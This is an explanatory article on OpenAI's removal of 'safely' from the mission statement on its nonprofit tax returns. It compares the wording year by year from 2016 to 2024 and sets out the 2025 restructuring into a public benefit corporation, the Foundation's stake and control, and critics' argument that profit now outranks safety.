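# OpenAI's removal of "safely" from its mission statement

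## What changed on OpenAI's tax form and who reported it

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is controlled by a nonprofit that describes its mission in a public tax return each year. For 2023, the nonprofit wrote that its mission was to build artificial intelligence that "safely benefits humanity". For 2024, it shortened the statement to one sentence and left out "safely". Alnoor Ebrahim, a management scholar at Tufts University, reported the change in February 2026.

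Both returns are public, so anyone can check the wording. People disagree about what the change shows, and the answer depends partly on what kind of form this is, when OpenAI filled it in, and what else OpenAI wrote on it.

### The form and the mission line

OpenAI's nonprofit is a tax-exempt charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. Such charities pay no federal income tax on their charitable work because they serve purposes the law favours, such as science or education, and donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. In exchange, board members may not take a share of the charity's earnings, and the charity must publicly account for itself once a year.

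OpenAI files Form 990 with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. The IRS's *Form 990 resources and tools* describes the form as the agency's "primary tool" for gathering information about exempt organisations, and most states use it to oversee charities. An organisation must file the full form once its yearly receipts reach $200,000 or its assets reach $500,000. The form covers income, spending, grants, salaries and board members, and is public except for some details about donors. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a page in the news organisation's free archive of charity returns, has OpenAI's filings from 2016 to 2024.

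The mission line appears on the form twice, under slightly different rules. According to the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990 Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), the filer uses Part I, line 1, on the front page, to describe either its mission or its most significant activities of the year, "whichever the organization wishes to highlight". In Part III, line 1, on the next page, it must describe its mission as its mission statement gives it or as its board has otherwise adopted it, or enter "None" if the board has never adopted a mission. OpenAI put identical text in both places in 2023 and did the same in 2024, so the two entries can be treated as one mission line for each year.

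The return covers the nonprofit's own finances, which are tiny next to those of the business that sells ChatGPT. In 2024 the nonprofit had revenue of $691,271 and spent about $7.8 million, nearly all of it on grants. But in both returns OpenAI wrote that each of its related organisations, which include the for-profit companies, is "legally bound to pursue" the nonprofit's mission.

### The two texts

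The table shows the full mission lines from OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 and 2024 side by side, divided by topic. The missing apostrophe in "OpenAIs" is in the originals.

| Topic | 2023 return | 2024 return |
|---|---|---|
| The task | "OpenAIs mission is to build general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI)" | "OpenAIs mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence" |
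| The aim | "that safely benefits humanity," | "benefits all of humanity." |
| Money | "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." | (nothing) |
| Outlook | "OpenAI believes that artificial intelligence technology has the potential" | (nothing) |
| Expected effect | "to have a profound, positive impact on the world," | (nothing) |
| Conduct | "so our goal is to develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology," | (nothing) |
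| Who gains | "ensuring that its benefits are as widely and evenly distributed as possible." | (nothing) |

OpenAI replaced a 63-word mission statement with a 13-word one, removing almost everything else along with "safely". It cut "safely" from the first sentence and the goal of developing and responsibly deploying "safe AI technology" from the second. It also dropped the statement that it was free from any need to generate a financial return, and its aim of spreading the benefits of AI as widely and evenly as possible. Most headlines have focused on "safely", but the removal of the clause about financial return is at least as striking, given that OpenAI had just reorganised itself to raise more money.

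The rest of the wording also changed. The mission is now to ensure an outcome rather than to build something, and an organisation could in principle pursue that outcome without building anything. "All of humanity" may preserve part of the old promise about distribution, but the new line has no equivalent of "evenly". "General-purpose artificial intelligence" has become "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Taken literally, the new mission concerns a narrower class of machines.

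The 2023 mission's wording still appears, almost unchanged, further down the same page as the Part III mission line. In the section where charities describe what they accomplished during the year, OpenAI said it had formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, "recognizing the importance of building general-purpose artificial intelligence that safely benefits humanity". The 2023 return has no equivalent passage, so someone must have written the old wording into the new form. They may have drafted the passage before the mission line changed, or the old wording may still have seemed the natural way to describe what OpenAI does. The nonprofit also reported $1 million for an "AI Safety Fund" and a series of grants to universities for "superalignment" research, OpenAI's name for work on keeping AI systems under control once they are more capable than people.

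These passages show that OpenAI did not delete every reference to safety from the return. But a description of one year's work is weaker than a statement of purpose, and the mission statement still omits "safely."

### The nonprofit and the company

The mission line on the tax form belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the original nonprofit, which was called OpenAI, Inc. until 28 October 2025. A separate organisation, OpenAI Group PBC, builds and sells the products. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a public benefit named in its charter. Both organisations took their present form on 28 October, when OpenAI completed a restructuring that gave investors ordinary shares in the business.

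The Foundation appoints the Group's directors and owns about 26% of the company, a stake OpenAI values at about $130 billion. Microsoft owns about 27%, and employees and other investors hold the rest. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, OpenAI's position is that the nonprofit exists to ensure that AI benefits humanity, and that keeping both shares and control lets it give away more as the company earns more.

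Form 990 is the Foundation's return. The Group, as an ordinary taxable business, does not file one.

### When OpenAI filled in the form

The return with the new line covers the calendar year 2024. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed it on 17 November 2025, almost three weeks after the restructuring closed. The timing mostly reflects the tax calendar. A charity that keeps its books by the calendar year must file its return by 15 May but can get an automatic six-month extension. In 2025 the extended deadline of 15 November fell on a Saturday, so it moved to Monday the 17th. Altman had signed the previous year's return at about the same time of year, on 13 November 2024.

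The people responsible for the return knew how the restructuring had ended, and parts of the form reflect this. OpenAI filed it under the name "OpenAI Foundation", which the nonprofit did not have at any time in 2024. It also applied the new name to past activities, changing the education programme it had called "OpenAI Scholars" in the 2023 return to "OpenAI Foundation Scholars". But elsewhere in the return, OpenAI described for-profit subsidiaries with a cap on what investors and employees could earn, an arrangement the restructuring had just replaced. The return therefore mixes 2024 facts with late-2025 labels, and the mission statement could reflect either period.

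The phrase "the 2024 mission statement" is slightly misleading, because it means the statement on the tax return for 2024 and is not evidence that OpenAI changed its mission that year. Schedule O, the part of the form for explanations, lists the change of name and its date but has no entry on the mission line. The two returns alone show only that OpenAI changed the text on its tax form at some point between the dates they were signed, 13 November 2024 and 17 November 2025.

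OpenAI said in Schedule O that an audit committee made up entirely of independent directors reviews and approves the return, and that every board member then receives it before filing. The form does not show whether any director paid attention to the new mission statement.

### How the change came to light

The return became public in November 2025 and attracted little notice for about three months. Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University's Fletcher School and Tisch College of Civic Life, studies how nonprofits are held accountable and how organisations that mix business with a social purpose govern themselves. He wrote that he noticed the missing word while reviewing OpenAI's latest return. He published his account in The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers, and argued that the change puts profit ahead of safety.

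The Conversation's article was online by Friday 13 February 2026. Users of the technology forum Hacker News were actively discussing it that day under a link posted by the user DamnInteresting, *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*. The Conversation lets other outlets republish its articles, and the Indian news magazine The Week ran a reprint, *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* (2026), with a dateline of 15 February.

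Also on 13 February, the software developer Simon Willison published *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, which compares every mission statement OpenAI has filed since its first tax return. Willison (2026) found that OpenAI added "safely" only in its return for 2022, kept it for 2023 and then dropped it.

Some later coverage missed this. In an article of 23 February, Fortune (2026) said that "safely" had been in every previous IRS filing. It had been in two, although OpenAI's mission lines had mentioned "safe" AI from the start. Fortune also called the 2024 return the last one in which the company claimed tax-exempt status as a nonprofit. The nonprofit has changed its name but remains a charity and must still file a return each year. The magazine credited Ebrahim as the first to notice the deletion, but he had written only that the change had gone largely unreported "outside highly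 specialized outlets".

These slips don't change the central fact that OpenAI removed "safely" from the mission line on its tax form and made the line much shorter. People disagree about what the change means. Ebrahim and other critics see new priorities in it, and think OpenAI has told the public, on an official form, that safety now matters less than profit. A more charitable view is that OpenAI replaced wording it had carried forward on its tax returns for years with the mission it already used everywhere else. A third possible view is that the line hardly matters, because any duties OpenAI has to build AI safely come from other documents, which regulators can enforce and which a tax return does not alter.

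## The mission statement in each tax filing, 2016 to 2025

OpenAI's returns for the nine tax years from 2016 to 2024 contain six different mission statements. All five versions before 2024 mention "safe AI technology", but only the one used for 2022 and 2023 includes "safely". OpenAI's stated commitment to safety is therefore six years older than the word "safely", and OpenAI removed both in its return for 2024.

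### Willison's comparison

Willison copied the mission statement from each return in ProPublica's archive, then had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, help him turn the nine texts into a git repository. Git is software that stores successive versions of a file and shows what each version added or removed. It also records a date for each version, so Willison faked the dates to fit the sequence. He published the result as a Gist, a public page on the code-hosting site GitHub, where the revisions page shows OpenAI's edits in order.

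The method reveals small changes that a person reading nine tax returns would probably miss, and Willison's account matches the wording of the returns. But he compared only the mission lines, not what OpenAI wrote about safety elsewhere on the form. As with the 2024 return, the year on a form is not the date of the edit, so a change in the 2018 return could date from well into 2019.

The table groups the returns by version.

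| Returns | Words | Wording on safety | Change from the previous version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, 2017 | 88 | "help the world build safe AI technology" | (first version) |
| 2018, 2019 | 64 | Same | Sentence on community and openness removed |
| 2020 | 60 | Same | "as a whole" removed; "We think" becomes "OpenAI believes" |
| 2021 | 62 | "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | OpenAI will build the AI itself; "most likely to benefit" becomes "benefits" |
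| 2022, 2023 | 63 | "safely benefits humanity", plus the 2021 wording | "safely" added |
| 2024 | 13 | None | One new sentence replaces the whole text |
| 2025 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

### Helping the world build safe AI, 2016 to 2020

The first mission line in OpenAI's annual return opened with the same words as the goal in its 2016 application to the IRS for tax-exempt status. *Documents show OpenAI’s long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* (Beaty, 2024), an Associated Press article, reported that goal, which was to "advance digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity "as a whole", without needing to make money from it. In the mission line, OpenAI also said it wanted to help the world build safe AI and to spread the benefits widely and evenly.

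The last sentence, on openness, said that OpenAI was trying to build AI "as part of a larger community" and wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". The charity registration papers that OpenAI (2017) filed in California have nearly the same passage, except that they say OpenAI "hopes" to build AI as part of a community. Even at the start, then, OpenAI described openness as something it wanted and hoped for rather than promised.

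OpenAI cut the openness sentence from the mission statement in its return for 2018 and left the rest unchanged. Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, a page built from the IRS's data on that return, gives the signature date as 15 November 2019. In 2019 OpenAI had also begun granting some of its people a share in the profits of its new commercial arm. A company with competitors has obvious reasons to keep its plans private, but it is a guess that OpenAI cut the sentence for that reason. On the same return, OpenAI answered "no" when asked about significant changes to its governing documents, so it was able to drop an aim from its mission statement without reporting any change to the legal documents behind it.

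The 2020 edit looks more like copy-editing. OpenAI removed "as a whole" after "humanity" and changed "We think" to "OpenAI believes", and the second change broke the grammar of the sentence, which now ran "OpenAI believes" and then "want to help the world". It's hard to see a considered change of policy in an edit that nobody proofread. (The 2024 mission line, with "all of humanity", put back roughly what this one took out.)

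OpenAI gave a second, shorter mission in its 2020 return, on the same page as the official one. In Part III, line 4a, where a charity describes its programmes, it gave its mission as "the development of Artificial General Intelligence that benefits humanity". This closely resembles the sentence that OpenAI moved into the official mission box four years later. No form of the word "safe" appears in the 2020 programme description, although the official mission above it promised to help the world build safe AI.

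### Building it themselves, 2021 to 2023

OpenAI rewrote both remaining sentences in its filing for 2021. Intellispect, another site that republishes charity returns, has the text. "Goal" became "mission", and "digital intelligence" became "general-purpose artificial intelligence". OpenAI also changed its aim from whatever was "most likely to benefit" humanity to building AI that "benefits humanity", which dropped the earlier acknowledgment that the benefit was uncertain.

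The second sentence changed more. OpenAI's aim had been to help the world build safe AI, but "the companys goal" was now to develop and responsibly deploy it itself. In one way this strengthened the wording on safety, because OpenAI took direct responsibility for what it released instead of offering to assist others. But it also dropped the idea of safe AI as a shared project, after OpenAI had already removed the sentence about a larger community.

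"The company" is an odd term for a charity to use for itself, and by 2021 this charity was building very little. Its staff fell from 113 employees in 2018 to 11 in 2020. Its spending fell from $51.5 million in 2018 to $1.4 million in 2021, according to figures ProPublica extracted from the returns. The research had moved to OpenAI, L.P., the for-profit partnership that the nonprofit controlled. From 2021 onwards, the mission line described the work of the whole group, even though the nonprofit filed the form.

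OpenAI then added "safely" in its return for 2022. It made only two other changes to the statement, putting the abbreviation "AI" in brackets and replacing "the companys" with "our". This was the first return it had to file after releasing ChatGPT in November 2022, and the programme description lists ChatGPT as the last of seven milestones. OpenAI did not explain the addition in Schedule O, so any link to ChatGPT is a guess based on timing. It did not explain the word's removal two years later either. In the 2022 Schedule O, OpenAI wrote that the board had reviewed and approved the full return.

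Adding "safely" to the first sentence made safety part of the definition of the mission, as well as part of the plan for achieving it. This was a real change of emphasis, but the next sentence already promised safe AI technology, as the statement had in some form since 2016.

In the programme description of the same return, OpenAI wrote that its related organisations (the for-profit companies) were legally bound to pursue the nonprofit's mission, "such as following uncompromised principles of safety and broad benefit" in their research and deployment, "unencumbered by profit incentives". This commitment to "uncompromised" principles is stronger than anything OpenAI has put in the mission line.

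In its return for 2023, which Altman signed in November 2024, OpenAI repeated the mission line word for word. But in the programme description it cut the passage about uncompromised safety and profit incentives, keeping only the first half of the sentence, which said that the related organisations were legally bound to pursue the mission. OpenAI therefore removed safety language from its tax form a year earlier than the coverage suggests.

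The cut may be innocent, since OpenAI shortened the whole programme description that year, replacing a long list of products and research schemes with a few sentences. It still reported safety research, including tests of whether its models could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The mission line also still had "safely" in it, so the duty to pursue the mission still covered safety. The cut matters more in combination with the next one. In the 2024 return, OpenAI again wrote that the companies are bound to pursue the mission, but by then neither the mission nor the sentence about the companies mentioned safety or profit.

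### What OpenAI removed in 2024

In all eight returns from 2016 to 2023, OpenAI described itself as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", referred to "safe AI technology", and said it wanted the benefits to be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". Over those years it changed almost everything else in the statement, including how it described what it was building, who would build it and how confident it was about the result. It dropped all three phrases in the return for 2024.

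The 2024 edit was a different kind of change from the four before it. It shortened the statement by 50 words, while no earlier edit had shortened it by more than 24. The 2016 text was still recognisable after the earlier edits, but the 2024 line shares hardly any wording with its predecessor beyond "OpenAIs mission is to", "benefits" and "humanity". It reads like a replacement taken from another source, so whoever made the change may not have considered each phrase separately. However, these three phrases had lasted so long that anyone comparing the two versions would have found their removal hard to miss.

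### Safety in the rest of the 2024 return

The 2024 form dropped "safely" from the mission statement but still refers to safety elsewhere. Its programme description contains "safe", "safely" or "safety" eleven times, compared with three in 2023 and seven in 2022. The 2024 description is longer than the 2023 one, but less than twice as long, so length alone does not explain the increase.

One of the eleven is the old mission wording, "safely benefits humanity", in the item about the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI reported that the committee, chaired by the director Zico Kolter, spent 90 days on recommendations in five areas, and that the nonprofit and its companies adopted them. Other items cover tests of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, by specialists in misinformation, hateful content and bias, and a partnership with Los Alamos National Laboratory on how scientists can use AI safely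 in laboratories. OpenAI also listed "deliberative alignment", which trains models directly on the text of safety rules, and two papers on red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

OpenAI ended the passage by saying that all this moves it towards "safe, effective, and productive" general-purpose AI that "benefits all humanity". It had ended the 2022 and 2023 descriptions with the same phrases. Somebody probably copies this text forward each year, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI thought in late 2025.

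A change near the top of the passage is better evidence, because someone had to make it. OpenAI described the public charities it had supported as "focused on technology, economic impact and justice" in its 2023 return, and as "focused on AI research, safety, and economic impact" in its 2024 return. The 2022 return had named some of these charities, including Black Girls Code and the ACLU Foundation, which few people would think of as AI safety organisations. So OpenAI presented its charitable record as more concerned with safety in the same return in which it removed "safely" from its mission statement.

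Someone probably edited the programme description in the 2024 return shortly before Altman signed it, and left "safely benefits humanity" in place. The description uses the name "OpenAI Foundation", which was less than three weeks old when he signed. In 2023 OpenAI had called the nonprofit "the governing body for all of OpenAI". In 2024 this became the governing body for "all of OpenAI Foundation", which would mean that the Foundation governs itself. It looks as if someone put the new name into old sentences without rereading them.

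All of this is evidence against a campaign to remove safety from the document. The change to the mission line could still have been deliberate, because a company can want to talk about its safety work and also prefer a mission that doesn't commit it to any.

### Corrections to the press accounts

Fortune's article *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) contains a mistake about "safely" that is contradicted by the article's own list of the statements. The list correctly shows the word first appearing in 2022.

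The number in the headline is also wrong. Gioino lists six versions of the mission statement, so it changed five times, in the returns for 2018, 2020, 2021, 2022 and 2024. Willison's comparison shows the same five changes.

Gioino also wrote that OpenAI had ended by "removing all references to safety in the 2025 form". This is the return for 2024, and calling it "the 2025 form" could lead readers to confuse it with the next one. Its mission line no longer mentions safety, but other parts of the form still do.

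The error about "safely" matters most, because someone relying on it would think OpenAI had abandoned a word it had used since its founding. Correcting the error makes the removal look less dramatic, but it does not simply weaken the critics' case, because OpenAI dropped an older and more concrete commitment to "safe AI technology" at the same time.

### The return for 2025

The New York Times reported on OpenAI's next return, for 2025, on 1 December 2026. *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), a post on the technology forum Slashdot, quoted the story a day later. Reporters were interested in the Foundation's wealth, as the headline suggests.

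The wording of the mission line in that return remains unconfirmed as of 5 December 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) covers the assets and the year's grants (about $41 million to more than 200 organisations) but does not mention the mission. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Times report, comes closest. It paraphrases a Foundation spokesperson's earlier remark that the shares would support the mission of ensuring that AI benefits all of humanity.

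That fits the 2024 sentence, and it would be surprising if OpenAI had gone back to the longer text. But this is a spokesperson's remark in translation rather than the text of a tax return, and it refers to AI in general, while the 2024 sentence uses "artificial general intelligence". It also doesn't show whether OpenAI kept "safely benefits humanity" in the programme description for a second year.

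## How OpenAI became a public benefit corporation

OpenAI has changed its legal structure twice, in 2019 and in 2025. Both times it said it needed more money than the existing structure could raise. The second change closed on 28 October 2025, 20 days before Altman signed the tax return that omitted "safely" from the mission statement. It removed the limit on what investors could earn but left the nonprofit with the power to choose the company's directors, two facts that many accounts conflate.

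### From donations to capped returns

OpenAI began in 2015 as a research lab with no products or revenue. OpenAI (2024) explained that a nonprofit had "seemed fitting" because its founders expected progress to come from the ideas of top researchers and thought large computers mattered less. Donors gave $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Elon Musk, a co-founder who later sued OpenAI. Microsoft's and Google's cloud businesses each gave at least $50 million in computing credits and discounts, and Amazon gave $1.8 million.

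By 2019 OpenAI had concluded that the most advanced AI would need more and more computing power. It estimated that building AGI would cost about $10 billion, far more than it could expect from donors, so it set up a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control and offered investors a limited share of the profits. The arm raised just over $100 million in its first round and then $1 billion from Microsoft.

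Instead of ordinary shares, these investors had a right to part of the profits until they had received a fixed multiple of their investment. Anything above that went to the nonprofit. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* gives the multiple as 100, so someone who invested $10 million could collect up to $1 billion. Few investments return 100 times their cost, so the cap would matter only if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable. AGI might make it so, and most of the money would then go to the nonprofit.

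This arrangement did not fit well with the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" in the mission statement. The phrase was defensible if it referred only to the nonprofit, which owed investors nothing, but the group as a whole had investors to repay.

### The 2024 round and the first plan

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. Under the terms of the deal, the investment could turn into debt if OpenAI did not restructure. OpenAI would then have owed the money back, whether or not it ever made a profit.

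On 27 December 2024, the board published a plan to turn the for-profit arm into a Delaware public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. OpenAI's mission would be the company's stated public benefit. Delaware introduced this type of company in 2013, and the education platform Coursera is one example. According to Fortune (2025), each one defines the social good it will pursue, and the definitions vary widely.

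Under this plan the new company would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares, at a value set by independent financial advisers, and would hire staff for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. The plan would have made the nonprofit a rich charity with no control over how OpenAI built AI.

OpenAI gave two reasons for wanting the change. Investors at this scale needed "conventional equity", and directors could not take investors' interests directly into account under the existing structure. In giving the second reason, OpenAI was saying that its directors had to put the mission ahead of investors and that it saw this as a problem. A public benefit corporation solves that problem by requiring directors to balance the mission against investors' interests. OpenAI later abandoned the plan to end the nonprofit's control,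 but it kept the balancing requirement.

### The reversal of May 2025

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. It said the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who later attached conditions to the deal. The for-profit arm would still become a public benefit corporation with the same mission as the nonprofit, and ordinary stock would still replace capped returns.

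Altman told employees in a letter that the cap had "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but no longer did with many strong companies in the field. This is a weak argument. Competition tends to hold profits down, so investors in a crowded field would be less likely to reach the cap and would lose less by accepting it. OpenAI's December explanation, that large investors wanted ordinary shares, is more convincing. In his letter to employees, Altman also wrote that making OpenAI's services broadly available required hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually require trillions.

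According to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025), Altman said SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, had reaffirmed its commitment to invest up to $30 billion even though the nonprofit would keep control. One investor's decision is limited evidence, but it suggests that uncapped returns mattered more to OpenAI's backers than who appointed the board.

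OpenAI still had to settle how much of the company the nonprofit would own. In September, OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor (2025), said in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* that the stake would exceed $100 billion. By then, OpenAI had reached a non-binding agreement with Microsoft.

### The deal that closed in October 2025

The final deal made the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, the second-largest single shareholder that OpenAI named, just behind Microsoft. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the percentages below. The first two values imply that the company is worth about $500 billion, and the third is calculated from that figure.

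| Holder | Share at closing | Approximate value | Power to appoint directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion | Appoints all of them |
| Microsoft | About 27% | $135 billion | None |
| Current and former employees, other investors | 47% | $235 billion | None |

Microsoft also secured access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, as Fortune (2025) reported when the deal closed. This access covers any models that count as AGI, and an independent panel of experts will now verify whether OpenAI has reached AGI. In return, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing. Altman reportedly took no shares in the new company.

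All shareholders now hold the same kind of stock, which rises and falls with the value of the company. Whether this is better for the nonprofit than the old cap depends on how much money OpenAI eventually makes. Suppose, as a simplification, that all the investors' caps added up to $1 trillion and investors had first claim on profits until they reached their caps. If OpenAI paid out $500 billion over its lifetime, the nonprofit would get nothing under the old system and $130 billion with a 26% stake. If OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would get $4 trillion under the old system and $1.3 trillion with the stake.

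Other shareholders now own 74% of the company, so the nonprofit receives the same amount under either system when total payouts reach about 1.35 times the combined caps (1 divided by 0.74). It gains from the restructuring if payouts are lower and loses if they are higher. The cap was worth most if AGI arrives and produces enormous wealth, which is the future OpenAI's mission is about.

The Foundation kept some extra claim on OpenAI's future growth through a warrant, which is a right to buy more shares at a set price. If OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, the Foundation receives additional shares, and the number increases with the price. A tenfold rise would value OpenAI at more than $5 trillion, ignoring any new shares.

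Some critics thought the nonprofit had sold too cheaply. Transformer quoted the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who argued that a fair price would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company. His estimate depends heavily on how likely one thinks the $5 trillion scenario is. OpenAI said that the nonprofit's board had independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously. But the same board was also responsible for the business, which needed the deal.

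### Ownership and control

The Foundation's power over the company comes from special shares called Class N common stock. Under the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI on 27 October, the Foundation keeps "control and oversight" of the company for as long as it holds these shares. Only the Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them, whatever the size of the Foundation's ordinary stake.

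Fortune's phrase for the outcome, "ceded 74% control", is therefore wrong. The magazine evidently subtracted the Foundation's 26% stake from 100% and treated the remainder as control. The other shareholders do own 74% of the company, but they cannot appoint any directors. The phrase is also misleading about ownership, because the nonprofit did not have a claim to all the profits before the restructuring. Investors and employees had held capped claims on them since 2019.

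The Foundation's control has limits. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that criticised OpenAI's plans, points out that the Foundation alone can appoint directors, but others can also remove them. A director could therefore be dismissed against the Foundation's wishes, although the Foundation would choose the replacement. The Foundation would also lose its guaranteed control if it gave up the Class N shares.

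A more immediate limit is that the two boards are nearly the same. At closing, the Foundation had eight directors, and seven of them also sat on the company's board. The eighth, Zico Kolter, chairs the Safety and Security Committee and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. OpenAI said that a second director would move to the same position within a year. When the Foundation's board appoints the company's directors, it is mostly appointing its own members. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance", which is a fair argument for efficiency. But a separate board would be better placed to overrule the company, which is the main purpose of the power to replace directors.

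Not For Private Gain argues that how OpenAI uses the new structure may matter more than the structure's legal terms, and lists five indicators to watch over the following year. The argument seems right, since the Foundation could hold these powers for decades without ever using them against the company's wishes.

### The Foundation's wealth

The Foundation is still a tax-exempt charity, despite Fortune's suggestion otherwise, and it has since filed its return for 2025.

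That return shows how much the deal changed the Foundation's finances. According to the New York Times story quoted on Slashdot, the Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and ended the year with about $167 billion. Almost all of this was a stake in the company: $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, which IT之家 describes as warrants.

Taylor (2025) announced the completed deal in *Built to benefit everyone* and said the Foundation would begin with a $25 billion commitment to health and curing diseases and to "AI resilience", meaning technical ways of limiting the risks of AI. He gave no timetable. IT之家 reported in December 2026 that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and had paid out several hundred million dollars, compared with about $41 million in grants in all of 2025.

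Tying the Foundation's budget to the company's success creates a conflict of interest. If the Foundation delayed a profitable product for safety reasons, it could reduce the value of its own endowment. Under the old structure it had less to lose, because it would have received large sums only after investors reached their profit caps.

The Foundation's stake has almost certainly fallen below the 26% that OpenAI published for October 2025, because the company has since sold new shares. In March 2026 OpenAI announced a round of $122 billion in committed capital at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026). If all of that money buys new shares and the Foundation bought none, its stake falls to between 22% and 23%, depending on whether the valuation includes the new money. This rough estimate leaves out the warrant,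 and shares issued to employees would reduce the stake further. The dilution does not affect the Class N shares, so the Foundation can still appoint the whole board as its stake shrinks.

### The planned stock market listing

OpenAI confirmed on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* still put OpenAI's value at $852 billion. The company said then that it had not decided when to list.

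The expected date of OpenAI's IPO has since moved back. On 19 August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027, if not sooner, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026). In September Altman ruled out 2026, saying that, with "everything happening with safety", it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Estrada, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, 2026). A researcher at rival Anthropic had just resigned with a public warning about the dangers of AI, and others were calling for the industry to slow down.

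Safety may have been part of the reason OpenAI delayed its IPO, but the company was also having trouble raising money. In September it hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By the end of October it had cut the target to about $20 billion because some investors had reduced their commitments, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026). It also lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion. About $11 billion had arrived by early November. On 1 December, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that OpenAI now expected to list in the first half of 2027 and was still looking for investors. The September alarm over safety cannot be the whole explanation for the delay, because Friar had named 2027 as the likely year weeks earlier.

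OpenAI needs the money because it spends far more than it earns. Radar Digital, again citing the Financial Times, put OpenAI's operating loss for the third quarter of 2026 at about $13.5 billion. Anthropic, which listed on Nasdaq on 19 November, reported a loss of $567 million for the same period in its prospectus.

OpenAI's prospectus is still confidential, so the public cannot see how the company would describe its mission to shareholders or whether it would mention safety. Under the regulator's rules, OpenAI must publish the prospectus at least 15 days before it begins presenting the offering to investors.

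## The view that the deletion puts profit above safety

Critics of the deletion think OpenAI revealed its priorities by shortening its mission statement. *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*, the copy of Ebrahim's article on his university's website, makes the case most fully. He thinks the edits "explicitly signal" that the company now cares more about profit than about whether its products are safe. His case also depends on who owns the company and who can hold its directors to account.

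### Ebrahim's argument

Ebrahim doesn't number his steps, but his argument runs roughly like this:

1. In its returns for 2022 and 2023, OpenAI said in a single sentence that its AI would "safely" benefit humanity and that it was "unconstrained" by any need to generate a financial return. It removed both statements in the same edit.
2. The edit coincided with a restructuring whose main goal was to attract private investment. Investors who had held capped claims on profits received ordinary shares with no cap.
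3. Neither the Foundation's mission nor the company's now "explicitly alludes to safety".
4. A nonprofit's board is responsible for upholding its mission, so it will be hard to hold either board accountable for a goal that the mission doesn't name.
5. OpenAI has therefore moved profit above safety, and the public has lost a way to object.

The fourth step is stronger than it looks, because one of the restructuring's safeguards depends on what the mission contains. As a condition of the restructuring, the company's directors must consider only the mission, and not money, when they decide questions of safety and security. Suppose OpenAI wants to release a hastily tested product that would help hundreds of millions of people. Under the old wording, a critic could object that the product might benefit humanity but would not do so safely. Under the new wording, the directors could reply that the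 product still benefits humanity because its benefits outweigh its risks. Outsiders would struggle to check that claim, because OpenAI has most of the information. Ebrahim adds that a public benefit corporation's board decides for itself how to weigh competing interests, and which benefits and harms to describe in its annual report.

The phrase "benefits all of humanity" partly answers this view because it implies safety from catastrophe, since an AI that caused one would benefit nobody. But it doesn't clearly rule out serious harm to a small number of users, which plaintiffs allege in the lawsuits that Ebrahim says make the deletion newsworthy. Directors could accept such harm and still claim to be serving humanity, unless "all" means every single person.

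Ebrahim also found it "hard to see how they might oversee themselves", because the boards have nearly the same members. This objection would apply even if OpenAI restored its old mission statement.

### The lost phrase about financial return

Some critics are at least as interested in the other deletion, which removed the statement that OpenAI was unconstrained by a need to generate financial returns. Willison noted that OpenAI was still "unconstrained" in the 2020, 2021 and 2022 versions. After the 2024 version dropped the phrase, he joked that OpenAI could "finally start focusing on that need to generate financial returns".

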